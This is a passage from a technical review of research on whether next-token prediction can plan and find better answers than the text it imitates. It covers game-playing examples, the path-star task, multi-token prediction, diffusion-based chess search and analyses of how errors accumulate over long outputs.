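Karan and Du's results suggest that, at least in some tasks, a base model's probabilities can be used to find better answers than choosing one token at a time gives. But their program finds those answers by generating alternative continuations and comparing them, which is a form of search. The argument for search in Go therefore applies in part to language models. An exact predictor can produce coherent text without search, but finding the best text usually takes search or further training.

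### Imitating players and doing better than them

The move that wins most often may also differ from the move players are most likely to choose. Suppose in some position players choose move A 80% of the time and win 30% of those games. They choose move B 20% of the time and win 90% of those games. An exact predictor that samples its moves will choose A and B in the same proportions. If it also plays the rest of the game as they do, it will win 42% of the time, as often as they did.

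One way to improve on this is to predict the moves that winners played. If every game record began with the result, a developer could start a new record with a win for White and have the model predict White's moves. An exact predictor would then give the probability of each move among the games that White won. White plays A and wins in 24 of every 100 games, and plays B and wins in 18. Given a win for White, the predictor would therefore assign A a probability of 24/42, or 0.57, and B a probability of 18/42, or 0.43.

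A program that plays A and B in these proportions wins about 56% of its games, up from 42%, but it would win 90% if it always played B. It plays A more often because A is so common that it accounts for most of the wins. Asking for winning moves therefore improves play less than asking for the move most likely to win.

Conditioning on a win multiplies each move's original probability by its chance of winning. The same form appears in the work of Blondel and colleagues. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model ideally multiplies each original probability by e^reward. Conditioning on a win corresponds to a reward equal to the logarithm of the winning chance. Doubling that reward raises B's share from 43% to 69%, and tripling it raises the share to 87%. Multiplying by the winning chances repeatedly has the same effect if those chances stay the same.

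Game records can also show a high win rate for a move that didn't cause the wins. B might have a 90% record only because strong players like it, and they would have won with A as well. Conditioning on a win could still help, because the model would then imitate those strong players for the rest of the game. But a program that played B and then continued like an average player would gain nothing from choosing B over A.

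Low-temperature sampling gives worse results in this example because the program plays A almost every time and wins only 30% of its games. It works well when the most common move is also a good one. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models by next-token prediction and sampled their moves at low temperature. Some of the models outplayed everyone in their training data.

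Their models, transformers with 50 million parameters, learned from the written moves of Lichess games, one character at a time, without a picture of the board or a list of the rules. Each model learned only from games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely option, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. The researchers estimated these ratings from 300 games per model against weak settings of Stockfish, so the exact figures are less certain than the improvement.

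Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose many players each find the best move in a position 60% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes. An exact predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest over the many mistakes. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, which none of the players does. But if most of the players make the same mistake, the predictor makes that mistake every time.

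They also prove that low temperature is essential for outscoring the best player in a simplified setting, where each recorded move comes from a player picked at random. An exact predictor that samples from its unaltered probabilities gets the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's score. The proof doesn't apply if some players appear more often in the positions they handle well.

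To find out where the gain came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by much more in a small share of positions. This fits their explanation, because weak players often play reasonably until one serious mistake decides the game.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, these players' moves varied less than those of the weaker groups. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The researchers claim only that their method removes errors, and say they have no evidence that it leads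 to new abstract reasoning.

Majority voting lets a model play better than the people it imitates when they make different mistakes, but it doesn't reliably find moves that most of them overlook. AlphaGo Zero overcame this limit by using search to find better moves to imitate.

A model may also need to know more than its play shows. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but predicting which word a particular person will make up takes a great deal of knowledge about that person. An exact predictor of weak chess players would play like them when it samples its own moves, but it would have to give the right probability to each of their mistakes, which may take more understanding of chess than the players have.

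### When the exact probability is too hard to compute

So far we have assumed that the predictor has exact probabilities, but computing them can be very hard. Suppose the text is a collection of puzzles, each with a list of numbers and a target. The solution marks each number yes or no, and the numbers marked yes must add up to the target. In one puzzle, the numbers are 14, 23, 31, 38, 47 and 52, and the target is 97. The text gives the answer straight away: yes, no, yes, no, no, yes.

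Checking this answer only requires adding 14, 31 and 52 to get 97. But the first "yes", for 14, is right only because 31 and 52 complete the sum. Since the puzzle has no other solution, an exact predictor must give that "yes" a probability of 1 before any of the answer is written. Six numbers have only 64 combinations to try, but 60 numbers have more than a billion billion, and no known method is always fast for puzzles with many long numbers.

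In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) prove that, for this reason, autoregressive models cannot represent some distributions over text. The proof covers models whose size and computing time grow no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, which includes standard language models. It assumes that NP ⊄ P/poly, as most computer scientists believe. Roughly, this means that for some puzzles with easily checked solutions, no fast method works at every puzzle length, even with a moderate number of hints for each length. A trained model's parameters act as such hints, so more training data cannot remove this limit.

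The proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by values, true or false, that make the formula true. Deciding whether such values exist is a famously hard problem. Take any formula F and form "F or not A", where A is a new variable whose value comes first in the answer. The new formula always has a solution, because setting A to false satisfies it. It has a solution with A set to true only if F has a solution. An exact predictor therefore gives "true" a probability above zero as the first symbol of the answer exactly when F can be solved. Computing this one probability would solve the hard problem, so no fast predictor can get all such probabilities right.

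Lin and colleagues show that, for some distributions, no model of this kind can guarantee even an approximate probability within a fixed factor of the correct one, however large the factor.

This is consistent with Blondel and colleagues' theorem, which allows a model as large as a table that could store the answer to every puzzle up to a given length. Such a table quickly becomes impossibly large as the length grows. A whole-sequence model avoids this problem because it only has to check a finished answer, but generating answers from it is hard. A next-token model can also avoid it by using much more computation per token or by writing out intermediate steps before the answer.

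Another approach is to have a next-token model process possible continuations before it predicts the next token. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) reports that such models outperformed larger ordinary transformers on several tasks. On some of those tasks, however, the benefit may have come mostly from the extra computation rather than from the content of the continuations.

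The impossibility result concerns the hardest puzzles as they grow longer. Many puzzles are easy, and a model can learn shortcuts for kinds that are common in its training data. The result also doesn't show that ordinary stories, programs or proofs contain many next tokens that are this hard to predict.

A milder version of the problem is probably common, because people often write down a conclusion before the reasoning that led to it, or revise an opening after they have found the ending. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues) points out that a standard language model produces every token with a single forward pass, which may be too little computation for difficult tokens. An author may have spent a week deciding where the baker should hide her key, but the model gets no extra computation to predict the hiding place.

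## Planning tasks that next-token training fails to learn

Blondel and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible next-token model, but training may never reach it. Training makes small changes to a network's parameters, each of which slightly lowers the loss. This works well when a partly correct procedure predicts better than none. Suppose a task takes five steps and a mistake in any of them makes the answer no better than a guess. A network that had learned four of the steps would have the same loss as one that had learned none, so nothing would guide it to the fifth, even if it had enough layers to carry out all five.

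In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can create this problem in an otherwise easy task. They designed such a task, now known as the path-star task, to demonstrate this.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a start node with several arms leading away from it that never branch or meet. The model receives the connections in random order, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the nodes from the start to the goal. The nodes are labelled with numbers, and each graph uses new numbers.

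Suppose the start is 7 and there are three arms:

- 7, 31, 9, 50
- 7, 5, 12, 40
- 7, 28, 66, 3

If the goal is 40, the training sequence looks like this, apart from the punctuation:

12 40, 7 31, 66 3, 5 12, 9 50, 7 28, 31 9, 7 5, 28 66; start 7, goal 40; answer: 7 5 12 40

Each connection begins with the node nearer the start. The model learns to predict only the answer, because the graph is random.

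The easiest way to solve the puzzle is backwards. The connection that ends in 40 begins with 12, and the one that ends in 12 begins with 5, so the path must go through 5. But the model has to write the 5 before the 12 and the 40, and under teacher forcing it faces three separate problems:

1. After 7, it should predict 5. Three connections begin with 7, and only the goal shows which is right, so the model has to trace an arm.
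2. After 7 and 5, it should predict 12. The correct 5 is already in the input, and only one connection begins with 5. The model can copy the other number in that connection.
3. After 7, 5 and 12, it should predict 40. It can copy again, this time from the connection that begins with 12.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The rule is simple, so a model learns it early. From then on, nodes 12 and 40 add almost nothing to the loss. Yet the model could have learned the backward solution from these nodes, since they are the intermediate steps of that solution.

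That leaves one node to learn from. A model that copies correctly and guesses the arm has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, on the 5 and almost zero on the other two nodes. An exact predictor would have zero loss on all three. To become one, the model has to find a whole chain of operations at once. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, there are 10,000 possible chains, and only the correct one predicts the first node better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue from this, without a formal proof, that learning such a task takes exponential time, but the argument needs assumptions that may not hold here. For example, every step of the backward solution is the same operation, so a network that tends to repeat one operation would have only ten chains to try.

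### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small 12-layer transformer, a pre-trained GPT-2 Large with 36 layers, and Mamba, a recurrent model. They tested each model on new graphs of the same shape as its training graphs. The table gives the percentage of paths the models got entirely right when each arm had five nodes, including the start.

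| Model | Training | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Standard | 49.8 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Small transformer | Reversed path | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Small transformer | Earlier nodes hidden | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | Standard | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | Reversed path | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | Earlier nodes hidden | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
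| Mamba | Standard | 48.5 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Mamba | Reversed path | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Mamba | Earlier nodes hidden | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With standard training and up to ten arms, all three models did about as well as picking an arm at random and following it to the end. They had memorised the right first nodes for the graphs in their training data, which didn't help with new graphs. To check for the copying rule, the researchers put a randomly chosen neighbour of the start into the model's answer. The models then followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. The model goes wrong at the first choice and makes almost no mistakes afterwards, which differs from the more familiar worry that small errors build up over a long text.

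The two other kinds of training test this explanation. When the path is reversed, the model writes 40, 12, 5, 7 and can find each node by looking up the one before it. This is still ordinary next-token prediction with teacher forcing, but it succeeded on all the graphs tested except those with 20 arms, where only GPT-2 Large learned the task. The failure therefore depends on the order in which the answer is written. Reversing isn't a general remedy, because nobody can reverse a proof or a story before knowing how it ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan also cite a finding that language models predict natural text less well backwards.

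In the other version, called teacherless training, the researchers replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with a meaningless token. With no correct nodes to copy from, the model had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large learned the task with up to ten arms, and it learned the nodes near the goal first, as it would if working backwards. But the method often failed because the models couldn't fit even the training data. GPT-2 Large also solved none of the graphs with two arms of 20 nodes.

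In a further test, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, and it still did no better than chance. The copying rule therefore removes the help that the rest of the path could have given in learning the first node, rather than actively interfering with that learning. The first node is too hard to learn without that help.

### Later work on the same task

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with small transformers, training 11 on each version of the task from different random starting points. None learned the original version, but all learned the reversed one.

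The model sees the correct earlier nodes in training but has to rely on its own predictions in use. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists this mismatch as a further cause of the failure. The mismatch can't explain the failure, because the model still failed when Frydenlund supplied the correct nodes during testing.

The format of the puzzle affects whether a model learns to solve it. A model like GPT-2 works from left to right, so when the goal comes last, the model can't use it while processing the connections. Frydenlund moved the start and goal to the front and kept each arm's connections together in their proper order. With ordinary next-token training, the model then learned to choose the right arm in every run, with up to five arms. This version is much easier, though, because a model can find the goal in the list and jump back a fixed number of places to the arm's first node.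 When Frydenlund shuffled the connections again, every run failed.

The training data also let a model fit accidental patterns that have nothing to do with the goal, because there are so many possible graphs that it almost never sees the same one with two different goals. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different goal. The GPT-style model still failed, but the copies helped a model that reads the whole graph in both directions before writing the path node by node. On graphs with three arms, that model learned the task in 3 of 11 runs, or 5 of 11 with two extra goals per graph. It was still trained by teacher forcing, so teacher forcing alone doesn't make the task unlearnable.

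A larger model that could attend in both directions, including within the answer, learned the task in 43 of 44 runs. It was trained to fill in hidden nodes anywhere in the path rather than to predict the next token.

Frydenlund also proved that a GPT-style transformer can represent a solution to the original task, but none of the training runs found one. The failure seems to come from a combination of the training objective, the left-to-right design and the shuffled list.

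### Whether ordinary text sets the same trap

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token training can fail to teach a model to plan stories. They imagine a plot in which Bob turns on his friend Alex, loses, and reveals that he was a double agent who failed on purpose. A writer has to decide on this explanation before writing the betrayal. But during training, the model is given the betrayal before it has to predict the explanation, so it can predict the explanation fairly well without learning how a writer would have prepared for it. They conjecture that such a model would produce arbitrary twists and then force a resolution. They haven't tested this, and they write that it's unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

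In a test on three-digit addition, where the first digit of a sum depends on carries from the digits to its right, a small transformer learned fastest when it wrote the sum backwards, more slowly with teacherless training, and most slowly in the usual order. In this case, the usual order made learning less efficient but did not prevent it.

The path-star task is an extreme case because each node after the first follows with certainty from the one before it, so the model can predict the rest of the path perfectly and learn nothing more from it. In a story, the earlier sentences only narrow down what comes next. If a baker hides a key in a flour tin, it becomes more likely that someone will find the key, but predicting who finds it and when takes further knowledge of how such stories work. Some of that knowledge also helps predict where a baker might hide a key.

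The task also states its goal in advance and accepts only one first step. A request for a story that ends with a key in a flour tin sets a similar problem, but many openings could lead to that ending. Frydenlund expects the failure in problems where a model must piece together a graph from shuffled connections, and doubts that it extends to tasks without these features.

Natural text also contains outlines, worked solutions and explanations of how people reached a decision. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a model can avoid the trap if it learns from intermediate steps written before the answer, or if its earlier training included similar problems with their steps. GPT-2 Large had learned from a large amount of web text and still failed, so any hints in that text were not enough for this task. The model was already old and small in 2024, and they didn't try larger ones.

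Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) show in *Planning with Transformers* how much written steps can help. They trained small transformers from scratch, with the standard next-token loss, on the individual instructions of a planning procedure. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one instruction might be to move four disks to another peg. The model learned to break this into moving three disks out of the way, moving the fourth, and putting the three back on top. An external program stored the instructions and passed them to the model one at a time.

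The method solved over 99% of new problems in two other puzzles, rearranging stacks of blocks and sorting pancakes by flipping part of the stack. In the Tower of Hanoi, it averaged 92% on problems with 1 to 15 disks, the largest of which takes 32,767 moves. Most of the errors came from arithmetic with numbers the models hadn't seen in training. The researchers chose the planning procedures and the outside program kept track of them, so the models didn't have to discover how to plan. But the results show that next-token training can teach each step of a long plan when the training data spells the steps out.

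### Predicting several tokens at once

Another remedy keeps the text as it is and changes what the model has to predict. In multi-token prediction, a network has several output layers, called heads, on top of the layers they share. From the same text so far, the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. With k heads, the loss at position t is

−(1/k) × [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log p_k(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

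With one head, this is next-token prediction. With two heads, the model in the example has to predict both 5 and 12 when it has seen only the graph and the 7. It can't get the 12 by copying, because the 5 isn't in its input yet.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares next-token and multi-token prediction on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of training data. With a second head for multi-token prediction, a 16-million-parameter model reached 100% after training on half a million examples. The model still wrote its answers one token at a time using only the first head, so the second head helped by changing what the shared layers learned.

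They then removed the shortcut by using trees in which the path divides in two at every step, so that no node determines the next one. Next-token prediction began to work, and it improved with more data and larger models. This supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's account of the shortcut and suggests that next-token training works better when every step involves a choice. But multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so avoiding the shortcut can't be its only advantage.

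Huang and colleagues also tested two harder puzzles. In Countdown, the solver must find a calculation that turns given numbers into a target. In 3-SAT, the solver must find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved.

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (next-token prediction) | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
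| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain is small on Countdown but very large on 3-SAT. Lin, Jaech and colleagues' impossibility result used the same kind of logical puzzle, but it concerns puzzles of growing length. At the size tested here, a network that answers with its first head alone can solve most of these puzzles, so the 10.4% reflects a failure of next-token training rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

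To find out why the extra heads help, the researchers analysed a simplified transformer with two layers on a very small graph. Suppose its arms are 7, 5, 4 and 7, 2, 9. The input lists the connections as 2 9, 7 5, 5 4, 7 2, then gives the goal, 4, and finally the start, 7. The model should predict 5. It can do so in two steps:

1. In the first layer, each position collects the token just before it. The final 7 collects the goal, 4. In the connection 5 4, the 4 collects the 5.
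2. In the second layer, the final 7 looks for the goal in the list of connections. It finds the 4 in 5 4 and takes what that position collected, which is the 5.

With two heads, the second head has to predict the token after next, which is the goal. The goal always comes just before the final 7, and in this model the second head reads directly from the first layer. The easiest way to lower the second head's loss is therefore for the first layer to collect the preceding token, which is step 1. The second layer then only has to learn to match the goal with its place in the list.

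Under next-token prediction, the first layer gets its training signal only through the second layer, which initially weights all positions equally. The right answer, 5, is somewhere in the list but never just before the final 7. Training therefore pushes the first layer to spread its attention over the list and away from the goal, which is the opposite of what step 1 requires.

The proof applies to a much simpler network than a real language model. The network's two layers are trained one after the other, and the proof depends on the goal being placed next to the start. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected ordinary training to work easily on graphs with such short arms, so the simplification may exaggerate the difficulty. But Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes.

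A model trained with multi-token prediction is still a next-token predictor in the form of its output, but not in its training objective, because the extra heads train it to carry information about later tokens. Several large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Next, already use multi-token prediction in training. If such a model plans well, this doesn't show that next-token prediction alone would have been enough.

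### Latent lookahead

Multi-token prediction changes training but doesn't give the model more computation for choosing each token when it writes. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues change the training and also add computation. They use a Sudoku row to show why the extra computation helps. If the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3 and a later one can only hold 3, the first must hold 1. A model that fills in the cells from left to right has to take the later cell into account before it writes the first.

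In latent lookahead, the model pauses at selected positions before writing a token. It feeds the activations from which it would normally predict the next token back in as an extra input, without turning them into a token. It repeats this a fixed number of times, producing a row of latent inputs. During training, the model learns to predict the next token from the first latent input, the one after from the second, and so on. Each latent input can use information from all the others, so what the model works out about a later token can change its prediction for the first. The model then writes only the token predicted from the first latent input.

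Noci and colleagues compared this with standard training and with a version that added the same number of blank tokens, which give a model more computation but no future tokens to predict. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Standard | Blank tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA (reasoning questions) | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
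| Maze | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Extra computation alone accounts for about half of the gain on the small Sudoku but none of it on the full-sized one, where the whole gain comes from the lookahead. The maze results hardly differ. In the Sudoku and ProsQA tests, the number of latent inputs equalled the length of the answer, 70 tokens for the full-sized Sudoku, so the model could in effect draft the entire answer before writing any of it. Using that many latent inputs would be impractical for a long document. Training is also slower because the latent inputs must be computed one after another.

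The model still generates one token at a time, and its loss still includes ordinary next-token prediction. But it is also trained to predict tokens further ahead, and it deliberates before it generates text, so neither its training nor its generation relies on next-token prediction alone.

### Diffusion over future chess moves

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* and give up the left-to-right order. Their chess program, DiffuSearch, drafts its next move together with the moves and positions that might follow, then revises the draft. They trained its network to restore hidden parts of lines of play in which Stockfish chose the best move for both sides.

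To choose a move, the program starts with the current position, followed by blanks for the next four moves, counting both sides, and the positions between them. The network fills in every blank at once. The program keeps the tokens with the highest probabilities, blanks out the rest and runs the network again. After 20 rounds, it plays the first move of the finished line. The network can use the tokens both before and after each blank, so a reply that appears in one round can change the first move in the next.

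The researchers compared DiffuSearch with transformers of the same design, each with about 7 million parameters. One learned to copy Stockfish's best move. Another scored every legal move, as in Ruoss and colleagues' strongest method. A third program ran a tree search of 100 simulations, using one network that copied moves and another that scored positions.

| Program | Elo, 10,000 games | Puzzles solved | Elo, 100,000 games | Puzzles solved |
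|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying moves | 1,075 | 4.0% | 1,467 | 20.8% |
| Scoring each move | 1,294 | 12.7% | 1,521 | 24.3% |
| Tree search | 1,186 | 6.9% | 1,469 | 20.7% |
| DiffuSearch | 1,728 | 39.5% | 1,995 | 58.5% |

The numbers of games are the sizes of the training sets. With the smaller set, DiffuSearch was rated 653 points higher than the network that copied moves, which corresponds to an expected score of about 98% against it.

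Its lead over tree search is weaker evidence about search than it seems. Search added 111 points to the move-copying network with the smaller set and only 2 with the larger one, far less than it added to Leela's network, probably because the position-scoring network here was weak. All these programs are also much weaker than the best searchless ones. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, with nearly 40 times as many parameters and far more data, solved 95.4% of puzzles from the same source. The experiment shows that drafting a continuation helps a small network with little data, but it didn't test whether a strong one would benefit as much.

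Ye and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. An ordinary transformer matched Stockfish's choice 22.1% of the time when it learned only the move, and 27.4% when it learned to write the move and then the continuation. It still reached 26.6% when the continuation contained only moves, without the positions between them. DiffuSearch matched Stockfish 41.3% of the time when trained on the full lines, but only 15.1% when the positions were removed, which is worse than the transformer trained on single moves. DiffuSearch therefore benefited from predicting the continuation only when it also learned to predict the resulting positions.

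DiffuSearch learns to restore missing tokens using the tokens on both sides, and it can change its first move until the last round of revision, so it isn't a next-token predictor in either its training or its output. Ye and colleagues call this implicit search. The program does look ahead, but it doesn't search in the usual sense, because it revises a single line of play and never compares several.

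## Whether small errors ruin long sequences

The path-star failure arises in training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* separately discusses a better-known objection to language models, that small errors build up during generation even when a model starts well.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the objection in a 2023 debate, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose that at each token a model has a chance e of leaving the set of acceptable answers for good. If these chances are independent, the chance of still being in the set after n tokens is

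(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, this is about 37% after 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. Although the formula makes long outputs look hopeless, it also implies that a small gain in accuracy per step can make a model useful for much longer tasks.

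LeCun's formula assumes that every token has the same chance of being an error, independent of the other tokens, and that the model never recovers from an error.

### Uneven errors and recovery

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first assumption. It argues that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, where the text could go in importantly different directions, and that most other tokens are nearly certain. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, the chance of a correct text is about

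(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 20 key tokens in 1,000, an error rate of 1% on those and 0.001% on the rest, the chance is 81%.

This is much better than 1 in 23,000, but almost all of the improvement comes from assuming fewer errors. If the same expected number of errors were spread evenly over the 1,000 tokens, the chance would still be 81%. Concentrating the errors helps with long texts only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text does. That may be true of a long description of something already decided, but it's less likely for a proof in which every line requires a new choice.

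The second assumption matters more. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates it, saying that a model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. A standard model can't delete a token, but it can write "that's wrong, because 31 and 52 make 83" and continue from the right number. Whether this counts as recovery depends on what the text is for. A reader who wants the answer to a sum loses little, but a program won't run if a sentence like that appears in the middle of its code.

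Suppose that a model on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and a model off track has a 20% chance of recovering. If x is the share of steps spent off track in the long run, as many steps must lead off the track as back onto it:

0.01 × (1 − x) = 0.20 × x

This gives x = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5%. The share is already 4.3% after ten steps and barely changes after twenty, however long the sequence is. In 1,000 steps the model goes wrong nine or ten times, each time for five steps on average. The chance of 100 steps without an error is 37% with or without recovery, so recovery doesn't help with a task that a single error ruins.

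A theorem in *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of how transformers handle problems with many dependent steps, leads to the same formula. If each step introduces an error with probability ε and the chance of recovering is at most c, the long-run chance of being wrong is at least ε / (c + ε). *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) cites work from 2023 as a formal proof of LeCun's view that language models are "exponentially diverging diffusion processes". But the theorem predicts near-certain failure only when c is much smaller than ε. That may well be true of long multiplication, where a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer by luck. If c is 20% and ε is 1%, the theorem guarantees only that the long-run failure rate is at least about 5%.

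### What happens when a copier drifts

Robotics researchers studied the same problem before large language models existed. In imitation learning, a system learns to act from records of an expert's actions. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the experts are the people who wrote the text and each token is an action. The records show only the situations the experts got into, so one mistake can put the system in an unfamiliar situation where it is likely to make another. For example, a system that learns from a careful driver has seldom seen what to do when the car drifts to the edge of the road.

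Suppose a copier makes a mistake 0.1% of the time in situations the expert would have reached, and gets every step after its first mistake wrong. On average it will make about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and about 19 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number. If its mistakes never led to others, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general result, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. A copier with error rate ε on the expert's situations can average as many as T²ε mistakes in T steps. This is a worst case, but the number does grow with the square of T in some problems, including a sequence prediction task learned by teacher forcing.

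Their remedy is DAgger, the method Eric Jang compared AlphaGo Zero's search to. In DAgger, the copier also trains on an expert's corrections of the copier's own attempts. Its mistakes then add at most about uTε to the total loss, where ε is now its error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small and the added loss grows only in proportion to T, but if even an expert couldn't recover, u can be as large as T and the added loss can again grow with T².

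Pre-training a language model involves no such expert. Yet Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation can avoid the penalty if it uses the logarithmic loss, which is the loss of next-token prediction. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the expert's average score exceeds the copier's by at most

8R × log(2M/δ) / n

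where n is the number of recorded sequences, M is the number of candidate models the training can choose from, R is the largest possible total score, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The length of the sequence doesn't appear. If a text gets a single mark between 0 and 1, the guarantee is the same for 100 tokens as for 10,000. If every step earns a mark, R grows with the length, so the gap grows in proportion to length and not to its square.

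The older analysis took the average error rate per step and allowed for the worst that could follow each error. Foster and colleagues use the chain rule, by which the logarithmic losses at each step add up to the loss for the whole sequence. A model that fits whole sequences closely can't drift far from them, because any drift would make its sequences differ from the expert's.

The guarantee requires one of the candidate models to match the expert exactly. It also requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, since otherwise a longer sequence means more to learn. People who write text don't always choose the same next word. For experts who vary in this way, the guarantee still doesn't depend on length when the whole text gets a single score, although the error shrinks more slowly as data accumulates. When every step is scored, the number of recorded sequences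 needed can grow with the square of the length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copier did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks. Small language-generation experiments gave largely the same result, with more exceptions.

The first condition is the doubtful one for language models. A network of limited size can't match the distribution of all the text on the internet, and the impossibility result of Lin, Jaech and colleagues shows that some distributions are out of reach for any fast model. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measuring how far a model's distribution over whole sequences is from the true one. Even when the best available model is close, next-token training may settle on one whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to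 the sequence length. Every objective that adds up a separate loss for each token has this worst case, so changing the loss helps only up to a point.

The data contain enough information to avoid this growth in error. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that extracts it, but the computation is impractical. They also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient method can come close to removing the growth for a simplified class of language models, though more computation can reduce it. These results concern the hardest cases. They show that errors can accumulate because a model is too limited for its data, but not how much this affects any actual language model.

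### Long runs of simple steps

Sinha and colleagues measured the effect with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out any working.

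All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with 99% accuracy at every turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69. Larger models completed considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do a single step.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues considered whether this was because the input was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When the history had no errors, models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length matters. The more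 errors the history contained, the worse they did, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

They explain that a model trained to produce the likeliest continuation will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* had suggested something similar a year earlier, after finding that models predicted the last digit of an answer better when given the correct earlier digits. On this account, self-conditioning is partly a success of next-token prediction, and is a fault only because the user wants the right total. Somebody who has got forty sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong, and an exact predictor has to allow for that.

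*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how earlier errors raise the rate of later ones. If the error rate with a clean history is q and each earlier error adds a constant c to the later rates, the error rate at step t is about q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. With q at 0.1% and c at 0.02, the rate reaches 0.7% at step 100 and 5% at step 200. The formula is an illustration whose constants were not estimated from data, and it stops being valid as the rate approaches 100%.

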